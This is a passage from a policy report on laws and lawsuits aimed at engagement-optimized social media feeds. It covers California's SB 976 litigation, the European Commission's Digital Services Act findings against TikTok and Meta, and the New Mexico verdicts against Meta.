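The software puts A first when it uses her data and B first when it doesn't, because B does better with teenagers in general. By the company's measure, the top post in her feed is now worth 0.50 to the company instead of 0.80. The loss is largest where tastes differ most. If every teenager liked dieting videos as much as she does, the averages would match the predictions for her and the order wouldn't change.

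A duty of care has a less certain effect, since a company can argue that a bedtime reminder was reasonable care. Under SB 976, the state only has to show that the girl's viewing history affected the order of her feed. It doesn't need to prove that she was harmed or find out what the company was trying to maximize.

But the company can still try to maximize watch time. It can rank posts by how long the average teenager watches them, test several versions of that ranking on large groups, and keep the one that teenagers watch longest. The Act makes the software much less effective at maximizing its objective for one particular girl, but doesn't change that objective. It also makes a better objective harder to pursue, because a company that raised w would also need her data to predict what she considers worth her time.

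If her parents consent, the old predictions can return with the old weights, and post A goes back to the top.

### Why the feed limits survived in 2025

NetChoice, the trade association that challenged the design code, also sued over SB 976. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit left the feed limits in place without deciding whether a personalized feed is speech.

An association can sue on behalf of its members only if the claim doesn't depend on facts particular to each of them. The judges thought NetChoice's claim did, because whether an algorithm is protected speech depends on what it does. An algorithm that carries out a company's editorial directions is likely to be protected, while one that just gives users what they appear to want probably isn't. NetChoice has more than a hundred members, but it named only six platforms it thought the Act covered and explained how only YouTube, Facebook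 and Instagram work.

NetChoice's facial challenge to the Act failed for lack of evidence, as its challenge to the design code later did. The judges could not tell whether the Act also applied to the feeds of ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com, because NetChoice had not given them enough information.

The rule on like counts was different because it worked the same way on every platform. The Act let a company show a minor a post, and presumably say that other people had reacted to it, but not say how many. The judges held that this restricted speech because of its content, which triggers strict scrutiny. They then found that California had a less restrictive alternative, which was to encourage companies to offer voluntary filters or to teach families about them.

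That alternative is an end-user tool, which few families are likely to turn on, so it will probably do much less than the default the court replaced. That default was a light restriction, since parents could switch it off.

The judges let the Act's private-account provision stand. Because the provision hides a minor's posts from strangers regardless of what the posts are about, they applied a milder test, which asks whether a law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than it needs to. They accepted that teenagers might spend less time seeking approval if they couldn't seek it from the whole world.

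NetChoice also called the phrase "addictive feed" pejorative and too vague. The judges agreed that a ban on "addictive" algorithms might be vague if the term were left undefined, but the Act defines "addictive feed" by the data behind the feed, without using the word "addictive". In some cases, a company might still struggle to say whether a post appeared because a minor follows its author or because of something else the company knows about her. In the judges' view, difficulty in applying a clear test doesn't make the test vague. The design code's phrase "materially detrimental" gave companies no clear test to apply.

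They also declined to rule on age assurance because nobody yet knew what the attorney general would require. The trial judge had found that some methods can estimate age without asking users for anything.

### A mirror or a message

Because the Ninth Circuit had asked for evidence about individual algorithms, Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases. On 5 August 2026, Edward Davila, the federal judge in San Jose who had handled NetChoice's case, refused to block the feed limits for any of them (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

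The companies said that their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the software predicts this from the user's past behaviour, without understanding the posts. Davila described the feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", with no message of its own for the First Amendment to protect.

The companies' evidence also describes what their feeds optimize. Meta told the court that it predicts the chance that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines such predictions into one score. It said models like these are common across the industry. By Davila's account, the companies cited the human decision to maximize engagement as a sign of human judgment. But YouTube's head of engineering for its recommender system said that it was "optimized for long-term user satisfaction".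 Both descriptions could be true if YouTube measures satisfaction partly by whether people come back, but the order doesn't establish whether it does.

Davila held that choosing to maximize engagement is not itself expression. If other courts agree, legislators will find it easier to regulate a system's objective, because a company could not claim the objective as its speech.

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that more evidence could still show that the rules are unconstitutional. The companies appealed that month and asked for the law to be put on hold during the appeal. Davila refused on 21 August because they had not shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

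They then asked the Ninth Circuit to block the law, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported in September. California responded in early October that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled since.

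### Is ranking editorial judgment?

The companies' main argument has three premises:

1. The First Amendment protects people who compile other people's speech, such as newspaper editors and parade organizers.
2. A personalized feed is a compilation of this kind, because employees decide what makes a post valuable and build those decisions into the software.
3. SB 976 restricts the compilation.

If all three are right, the Act restricts the companies' speech and California has to justify it.

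Davila accepts the first premise only when a compilation expresses something of the compiler's own, which a list sorted by date does not. On the second, he adopts California's analogy of a fill-in-the-blank sentence, in which the platform tells users it is showing them something because it thinks they will find it interesting. People at the company decide what goes in the blank when they ban nudity, but when the software shows someone a series of cat videos, the user's history fills it in rather than any executive's opinion of cats.

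The companies replied that moderation and personalization are too intertwined to separate, but Davila found that they happen at different stages. A platform first removes posts that break its rules, then ranks what is left, and the Act doesn't interfere with the first stage. Platforms can still recommend material that breaks their own rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that, at a hearing in June, California's lawyers described a girl who lost consciousness after a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves, appeared in her feed.

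The two stages are harder to separate than Davila suggests. He says himself that moderation sometimes demotes a post instead of removing it, and the demotion has to affect the ranking somewhere. A publisher also doesn't usually lose its rights by giving people what they want. A tabloid editor is still an editor when picking stories by their effect on sales.

EPIC, which supported California in court, answers the tabloid comparison by arguing that companies add engagement-maximizing features without regard to content. A tabloid editor reads a story before printing it, but a ranking formula can put a post first without anyone at the company knowing what the post is about.

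This answer works best against a company that ranks posts purely by predicted engagement. A company that accepts less watch time in order to promote posts it considers worthwhile would have a stronger free speech claim under the Ninth Circuit's approach, because it has a view about which posts users should see. Yet SB 976 would restrict both companies' personalized feeds equally.

The companies also relied on a 2011 Supreme Court decision, *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, which struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to target their sales pitches. They argued that if a drug company can use data to tailor its message, so can a social network. Davila replied that the sales pitch was already a message without the data, whereas a personalized feed could contain anything.

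Davila's reasoning could hurt the companies in other cases. Section 230 protects them less clearly for what they add than for what users post. The law firm Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes an assumed trade-off in which a platform that loses Section 230 protection for its own contribution should at least gain First Amendment protection. Davila's order calls this trade-off into question, so a company might be responsible for its recommendations without being able to defend them as speech.

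### Do teenagers have a right to recommendations?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, bases its case on the rights of readers. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, describes the brief EFF filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups argue that minors have a constitutional right to receive lawful speech, that recommended posts are the speech of other users, and that teenagers rely on recommendations to find it. Requiring a parent's permission therefore burdens that right, they say, even if the feed only reflects users' own behavior.

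This avoids the question of whether a company speaks through its ranking. Davila rejected a similar argument from Google because SB 976 removes nothing from any platform. A teenager can still search for a post or follow the person who made it. He contrasted SB 976 with a federal law that led most cable operators to stop showing sexually explicit channels for two-thirds of the day. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 2000.

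Search is a limited substitute, though, because people have to know what they are looking for. A 15-year-old who is confused about her sexuality, or who has symptoms she can't name, might learn the right words from a video in her personalized feed. She might also be the teenager least willing to ask her parents for consent. Calvert (2026) makes a milder version of this point in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Calvert writes that the ruling harms minors' ability to "efficiently view" lawful content they seem to enjoy.

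However, the EFF's description of the law is too broad. Mackey writes that it "prohibits teens from receiving recommended social media content from other social media users". The Act's definition covers only recommendations based on information about the user. A platform could recommend the same video about sexuality to all teenagers, or show it to anyone who searches for a related term. Without consent, it can't use information about a teenager to predict that she in particular needs the video. That can be a serious loss for some teenagers, but the same kind of prediction can lead a platform to show another girl a dozen dieting videos.

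The appeals court could agree with Davila about the mirror and still accept the EFF's argument. It would then have to weigh the burden on teenagers against the harm California wants to prevent. Davila did not have to do this because he found no likely violation of anyone's speech rights.

### Would the feeds become unusable?

YouTube hosts 20 billion videos, and users add hundreds of hours more every minute. The companies argue that nobody can find much in a collection this large by searching, so a feed that doesn't use personal data would leave minors with little they want to watch. MediaPost reported that Google also told the court the law would "prevent YouTube from providing safe, interesting recommendations to minors".

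The claim about safety is the weaker of the two. Platforms can still remove harmful videos, and Davila pointed out that the Act appears to exempt signals about whether a user is a minor, so YouTube could build one feed of suitable videos for all under-18s. But it could no longer notice that a particular teenager has watched too many videos about body weight and show her fewer, unless the exception for steps needed to comply with the Act covered this.

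Whether the feed would be interesting probably depends on the app. The adults in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues liked a chronological feed almost as much as the ranked one, but they already followed accounts whose posts could fill it. A teenager who opens TikTok and follows nobody would get whatever is popular, and many would find it dull.

California passed the Act because it thought personalized feeds held children's attention too well. A feed that holds attention less well will often seem worse to the person using it, so a duller feed doesn't necessarily mean the law has failed. The companies need to show that minors would lose access to things they value, not only that they would watch less. To help show this, a company could give teenagers a non-personalized feed for a month, ask whether they still found what they needed, and compare their answers with how much less time they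 spent.

### Feed limits and access limits in other states

New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in 2024. It requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing addictive feeds to under-18s or sending them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. Under rules that Attorney General Letitia James proposed in September 2025, users who are under 18 or have not confirmed their age would see posts from accounts they follow or otherwise select, in a set order such as newest first. Companies would have to offer at least one way to prove age without a government ID. If the final rules keep the set order, they would go further than California's Act, because software could no longer sort those posts by how long the average teenager watches them. The law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general completes the rules.

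Ohio and Florida passed laws to limit minors' access to platforms. Ohio's law requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account on many platforms. Florida's bars children under 14 from certain platforms with addictive features and requires a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. By the end of 2025, a federal judge had struck down Ohio's law, while the Eleventh Circuit had let Florida enforce its law during an appeal. The 2026 appeals, in the Sixth Circuit for Ohio and the Eleventh for Florida, concern who can have an account. Neither law regulates how a company ranks posts for the teenagers it admits, so a platform can use the same ranking formula for a 16-year-old in Ohio as for an adult. Florida's law gives platforms some reason to drop features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, since these features help determine which platforms the law covers.

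### What has changed for Californian minors

Nobody seems to have published evidence of what Meta, Google or TikTok changed for minors in California after the August ruling. The refusal to pause the law allows the state to enforce it, but doesn't show that the companies have switched off personalized feeds or asked parents for consent.

The Act would have supplied some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to report each year how many minors used their services and how many had a parent's consent for a personalized feed. The fewer parents consented, the more known minors would have a different feed. Davila blocked the reporting requirement in 2024 because he thought the disclosure served no compelling interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification*. California did not appeal that part of his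 ruling.

Outsiders can check whether a platform complies, which is unusual for a rule about ranking. A tester could open two accounts in California as 15-year-olds, follow nobody, and watch only dieting videos on one and only football on the other. If the feeds consistently diverge over the following week, the company is probably still using what each account watched.

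## The EU Digital Services Act and addictive design

California's SB 976 takes away some of the data behind a feed but lets the company keep maximizing watch time with the rest. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, makes them responsible for reducing the harm their ranking causes to both adults and children, but puts few limits on the data they use. In a preliminary finding under the Act on 6 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, told TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos. Neither Ofcom nor California had asked a company so directly to change what its feed optimizes. TikTok rejects the finding.

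### The duties that affect a feed

Article 28 of the Act requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. It also bans advertisements based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor. The Act has no matching ban for feeds, so a platform can still use a 15-year-old's viewing history to choose her next video.

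The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025. They advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want than to what their behaviour suggests, and to turn off autoplay and push notifications by default. The first recommendation amounts to raising w, the weight on the user's own opinion in the earlier example's formula. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when enforcing Article 28, according to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the body through which national regulators work with the Commission.

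The heavier duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, the companies that run these services must assess their "systemic risks" every year, including risks to minors and to anyone's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must consider how recommender systems contribute to these risks. Companies must also do an assessment before launching features likely to have a critical effect on the risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which may include changing the recommender system.

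Three other articles give users a choice or outsiders some information:

- Article 37 makes each company pay for an independent audit every year.
- Article 38 makes it offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling.
- Article 40 gives researchers access to data. It also lets the Commission require a company to explain how it designs and tests its recommender systems, which could reveal the objective.

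The risk duties also cover chatbots that very large platforms build into their services. The Board mentions concerns about chatbots and minors' mental well-being, and these platforms have to consider such risks. A stand-alone companion app has no such duty unless the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

### Why a risk duty can reach the objective

In an earlier hypothetical example, a teenager used her app less after a new default silenced its notifications at night, but her use returned almost to its previous level as the company's software adapted. The company would have complied with a ban on nighttime notifications throughout.

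Article 35 requires measures to be effective, but this one ends up having almost no effect. The Commission could ask why usage time rose again. If the cause is the ranking formula, or the tests the company uses to choose its weights, the company has to fix that too. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) applies the same reasoning to runs of harmful videos and argues that a measure is effective only if users get such runs less often and for less time.

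This is close to the repeated testing that Woods and Perrin proposed for Britain. The Digital Services Act also has no equivalent of the British rule that lets a company do nothing further once it has followed Ofcom's codes.

The disadvantage is that companies can't be sure what will comply. Article 35 doesn't specify how many minutes of use a measure has to cut, just as California's "materially detrimental" standard didn't specify how much lost sleep was too much. A company can spend heavily on a new default setting and learn years later that the Commission considers it inadequate.

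### TikTok Lite

The Commission's quickest result concerned a feature of TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. The feature, a reward programme, gave adult users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

On 22 April, the Commission opened a case because it suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the programme's risks before the launch, and was concerned that children could join because TikTok's age checks were weak. The Commission threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. This promise became legally binding on 5 August.

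The case took only 105 days, probably partly because TikTok could give up the programme without much harm to its main business. The points rewarded people for watching whatever the feed offered, so TikTok could remove them without changing any ranking weights.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission's broader investigations have taken much longer. It opened one into TikTok in February 2024 and one into Meta in May 2024, and took about two years to reach preliminary findings on addictive design in each. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission also consults the Board before making a final decision.

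Over nine months, the changes that the Commission wanted in the recommender systems became more specific.

| Preliminary finding | Main features criticized | Proposed change to recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 6 February 2026 | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalized recommendations | "Adapting" the system |
| Meta, 10 July 2026 | The same four, on Instagram and Facebook | Making the system "less engagement-oriented" |
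| TikTok, 6 November 2026 | Repeated recommendations of similar videos | No reliance on viewing time, more weight on stated preferences |

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It describes TikTok's time limits as easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the result of TikTok's own test of its 60-minute prompt. It also criticizes the parental controls for requiring time and skill from parents. It suggests disabling infinite scroll "over time" and adding effective breaks, including at night.

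The case against Meta is similar. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that Meta ignored how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. It also concludes that Meta's time management tools, including those switched on for teenagers, don't meaningfully reduce use. The Commission has examined Meta's internal data, but its announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. They also can't check Meta's claim that Teen Accounts reduced use at night.

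In both cases, the Commission relied on the companies' risk assessments and internal documents, their answers to its questions, scientific research, and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. This evidence is much broader than what NetChoice or California presented to the American courts. But the public has seen only summaries. These cite research only in general terms for the claim that endless new content puts the brain into "autopilot mode", and they do not give the size of the effect.

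The November finding concerns what the Commission calls "rabbit holes". The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, even if each is acceptable on its own. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and one described the investigation as "addressing a business model" (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

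TikTok denies all of this. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok gave a more detailed defence, reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, that pointed to its 60-minute default and to a guided meditation that interrupts teenagers' feeds after 10 p.m. RTÉ also reported the argument that more screen time only weakly raises the risk of encountering harm online. That may be a good answer to a complaint about harmful videos, but not to the February findings, which treat compulsive use as a harm in itself.

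No final decision seems to have followed in any of these cases. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok, the maximum depends on whether the turnover counted is its own or that of its parent company, ByteDance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) puts TikTok's turnover at over €30 billion, which would allow a fine of about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker uses the turnover of ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, and this would allow a fine of about $11 billion.

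The Commission might also lose in court. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta findings as contestable and their importance as more strategic and symbolic. One difficulty is that Article 35 leaves the choice of measures to the company. In February and July, the Commission offered its remedies only as examples. Even after a final decision, the company drafts its own plan for complying with Article 35, and the Commission then judges whether the plan is good enough.

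### What would happen without viewing time

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time as a metric for recommendations, give more weight to users' "explicit preferences", and make its controls easier to use (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The first two changes would alter the recommendation formula.

The scores of posts A and B from the earlier example change as follows when the company drops the watch term.

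| | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, without viewing time | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Post B, without viewing time | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

If viewing time is dropped from the formula and nothing else changes, A still ranks first because it also attracts more comments. But B then overtakes A once w exceeds 0.2, instead of 0.6 with viewing time included. The Commission's two changes therefore work better together than either would alone.

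TikTok could comply with the Commission's request and still optimize for retention if it kept choosing its formula's weights by testing which ones bring the most users back. *TikTok Algo 101*, the internal document that Hawaii quoted, named both retention and time spent as goals. The Commission's request, as Chan reports it, mentions only viewing time and only its use in recommendations. To prevent TikTok from optimizing for retention in this way, a final decision would also have to cover the tests used to choose the weights.

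Few users answer surveys or press "Not Interested", so TikTok would have much less data about what a new user wants, and its recommendations might get worse for a while. If they did, some of the fall in use would come from a duller feed rather than a healthier one.

### What companies disclose about themselves

The law firm Slaughter and May argues that Articles 34 and 35 "rely on self-incrimination". A company whose main commercial incentive is to increase engagement has to explain how engagement hurts its users, and the Commission then decides whether it has done enough. The company's obvious response is to write as little as possible about that harm.

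Isola reports that TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, for example, acknowledges two relevant risks: recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and recommender systems may contribute to extended use. But TikTok attributes the risks for adults to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". For teenagers, in a passage the Board quotes, it says the effects depend on "the specific circumstances and/or choices of the individual". TikTok rates rabbit holes, extended use and dangerous challenges together, in one broad category, as "Medium-High" risk before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

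TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes is "dispersion", which breaks up runs of similar videos on topics such as extreme dieting. Like YouTube's limit on videos about body weight, dispersion restricts the ranking without changing what it optimizes. TikTok doesn't disclose how many similar videos in a row it allows. As evidence that the risk has fallen to "Medium", it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the removals can't show whether it works.

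None of this shows what the For You feed is trained to increase. The clothing retailer Zalando was more forthcoming about its own recommendations. Its 2025 assessment, which the Board quotes, describes a loop in which users' engagement improves the system's data and better data makes recommendations more accurate, which can repeatedly expose users to the same beauty standards. Zalando has less to lose by admitting this because it earns money by selling clothes.

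Companies often have the missing evidence. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares TikTok's and Meta's European assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. TikTok's European strategy relies on tools that help users manage their time, but one internal document contains a warning that minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok also tracked how much its screen-time tools reduced use, and measured a reduction of a minute and a half for its 60-minute prompt. An expert for the plaintiffs puts the effect on minors much higher, at about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, though the two figures may cover different tools or users.

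These comparisons are limited because lawyers suing the companies selected most of the documents, some of which are several years old and describe only American users. The documents also contain little about the recommender systems. But they show that TikTok and Meta can measure how a safeguard affects time spent, so the companies chose not to include such figures in their European assessments.

The annual audits are supposed to catch weak assessments, but an auditor paid by the company can hardly check whether a safeguard works if the company hasn't supplied measurements of its effect. Outside researchers have had trouble too. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access even to public data, according to European Interest's *Commission*.

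The Board's yearly overview of risks could fill some of the gaps. In the July 2026 edition, the Board accepts that ranking by engagement may lead to "addiction-like behaviour" even when none of the content is harmful. It reports that some companies and campaign groups mentioned the importance of ranking for objectives other than engagement or watch time, but it doesn't name the companies, and mentioning this doesn't mean they have adopted such objectives. The Board declines to call any of the measures good practice, and warns that companies may favour measures because they are cheap. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the previous edition, argues that the Board needs to examine companies' assessments critically and make more use of outside research.

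The public record therefore contains one reward programme that TikTok withdrew and many safeguards that the Commission considers inadequate. Wood found that companies made more changes to their recommender systems as the Act approached, but those changes were meant to keep harmful content out. No company has published evidence that it replaced engagement as its target because of the Act.

Still, self-assessment has been more useful than the objection suggests. Martin reports that TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems the Commission raised in November. Once a company acknowledges in writing that its recommendations may extend use, it can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The assessments the Ninth Circuit blocked in California might have had a similar use.

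### How many people choose a feed without profiling?

Nobody seems to have published the number of users who turn off personalized recommendations, although the option has existed since 2023. The Board's 2026 report discusses these settings but doesn't include usage figures. TikTok's 2025 assessment reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU filtered out particular hashtags or keywords, but most of them were presumably still using a personalized feed.

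Probably few users switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling. Article 38 requires platforms to offer one but not to make it the default, so users have to find the option and then accept recommendations that aren't tailored to them. Chapman and Steinberg found that fewer than 2% of minors used many of the optional safety tools in the American documents. Those tools differ enough from a feed setting that 2% is only a rough guide.

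Companies could publish the share of users who switch to the feed without profiling, how long they keep it, and how much time they spend in the app before and after switching. But comparing users who switch with those who don't would be misleading, because those who switch may already want to spend less time in the app. A fair test would assign the feed without profiling to a random group of users.

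### What new EU rules would change

In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) argues that Europe needs clear, binding design rules instead of piecemeal fixes. She draws on Amnesty International research documenting how TikTok's For You feed can lead children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. The TikTok investigation supports her argument, since it took 33 months to produce a preliminary finding on rabbit holes, and a final decision would bind only TikTok. However, a general rule would change what recommender systems optimize only if legislators were willing to regulate ranking.

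The Commission's plans for autumn 2026 appear to focus on features. The proposed EU KIDS Act includes rules for chatbots. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that Isola still described as forthcoming on 9 November, may require businesses to give people effective controls for switching off autoplay, infinite scroll and similar features. These controls would help adults as well as children, and Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* (2026) notes that addictive design was supposed to be one of the law's main subjects. But a control that people must use themselves is weaker than having autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, which the Commission already wants from Meta. Neither the controls nor those defaults would change how the feed chooses videos.

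## Lawsuits and court orders against social media companies

The European Commission took 33 months to reach a preliminary finding on TikTok's rabbit holes. In about the same time, New Mexico sued Meta, won before a jury and then a judge, and obtained a $942 million judgment. The state did not rely on any law about feeds or defaults. Other states, school districts and families have also sued social media companies under general American law, much of it older than the internet. In August 2026, one group of these suits settled for up to $17.1 billion.

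### Suing without a design code

The lawsuits rest mainly on four kinds of claim. Each gives a company a reason to make its product safer, but the company can often address the claim without changing what its feed optimizes.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to prove | A possible answer that leaves the ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable injury | A stricter time limit |
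| Product liability | A dangerous design or a missing warning caused an injury | A clear warning |
| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | More accurate public statements |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right that everyone shares | Age checks, or money for treatment |

Negligence is the common-law version of the duty of care in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. The main difference is that nobody spells out the duty beforehand, so a jury decides after somebody has been hurt what reasonable care required.

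Public nuisance suits a state that wants to address harm to a whole population, because the state doesn't have to prove how each child was injured. It seems unusual beside the other claims against social media companies, since New Mexico's courts have used it against a smoky junkyard and a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater.

### Separating design from content

Section 230 is the main obstacle to all of these claims. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts therefore examine the source of the duty the company allegedly breached.

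Suppose that post A in the earlier example promotes extreme dieting, and a girl who watched it develops an eating disorder. If her family argues that the company should have removed the post, Section 230 will probably defeat the claim, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's role. If the family argues that the company should have built a time limit that worked, the claim has a better chance because it doesn't depend on any particular post. A claim that the company should not have tuned its ranking for watch time is harder to classify, because the tuning is a design decision that also determines which posts the company shows first.

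New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid found no binding precedent and relied on other courts' decisions. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites a 2021 Ninth Circuit ruling that Snap could be sued over a filter that, combined with a reward system, encouraged dangerous behaviour. It also cites a 2025 Nevada decision that allowed a claim about TikTok's addictive features because the claim arose from a duty to provide a reasonably safe app.

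The third decision Biedscheid relied on concerned a ten-year-old who hanged herself after TikTok promoted a "blackout challenge" video to her. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. That reasoning could give companies a First Amendment defence instead, a problem the Nevada approach avoids.

Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap wanted the Ninth Circuit to end some 2,400 federal suits, arguing that Section 230 also covers claims that they failed to warn users about addictive design. The judges rejected the appeal as premature on 10 August 2026, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the judges held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune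 from being sued. The companies therefore can't appeal on this point until a case ends.

The ruling let the suits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 defeats them, so the companies could still win many of them. The states' case against Meta might have given the Ninth Circuit an early chance to decide that question, but the case settled 16 days later.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

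A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that addictive social media apps had injured her. Snap and TikTok settled with her, while Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, went to trial and lost, according to TechYes' *Social media lawsuits meta facebook instagram tiktok* (2026). A jury can't, however, order a company to redesign its app.

New Mexico's case against Meta had two stages. In the first, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. On 24 March 2026, jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of minors on its apps (DRG News, 2026). They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

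The court had told jurors to count the minors who used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The penalty is therefore for what Meta told people, and Meta could avoid new violations of this kind by describing the risks honestly, without changing its ranking formula.

Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. On 6 August, he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Lubin (2026), in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters*, describes the ruling as the first public nuisance finding against a social media platform. Lubin testified for the state as an expert on remedies. Meta said it would appeal.

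### What the documents showed about Meta's goals

The most direct evidence about ranking comes from an internal Meta presentation of June 2023: "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." These terms are presumably the parts of the score that predict engagement, like the predictions of long watches and comments in the earlier example.

Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, testified that Meta uses rankings that maximize engagement for everyone, including teenagers. He listed alternatives, such as giving more weight to safety or education and asking users more often what they value. He also criticized Meta for commonly relying on very short experiments to evaluate changes when it could measure long-run value. A change that makes people stay longer this week will look good in a short experiment, even if they later regret the time.

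Other documents concern the features around the feed. A diagram in a May 2020 presentation shows fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and therefore to less time spent. According to several witnesses, a 2018 internal report described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". In August 2022, Meta's researchers estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at times when most people would be losing sleep.

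Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the platform's ranking had become better at identifying people's interests and connecting them with content they would like. But Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer who later tested Teen Accounts, had already told the jury that the product would do the same for a man interested in little girls. In an internal study from June 2019, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. A system that predicts engagement without accounting for who is engaging, or why, can produce this result without anyone intending it.

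Judge Biedscheid found that engagement dominated the ranking and that Meta's researchers knew many teenagers had trouble controlling their use. From this, the judge concluded that Meta had knowingly designed for engagement in ways that harmed teenagers. The findings don't cite a target for how long teenagers should spend on Instagram. They also don't describe an experiment in which Meta measured how much a safer design would reduce use, as TikTok did with its 60-minute prompt, or executives rejecting a proposal to change the teenage ranking.

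After the ruling, Meta said its critics made "claims that misrepresent the facts", according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that in the states' later trial, Meta's lawyers called its safety practices best-in-class.

### The dispute over causation

Meta's experts told the New Mexico court that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Meta also pointed to other causes of teenagers' problems and to other apps. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram.

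Zachary Ward, a health science expert whose figures the state used, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media. Among children with at least one mental health concern, his estimate was 21%. He used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusted for other factors recorded in it, and reviewed the medical literature.

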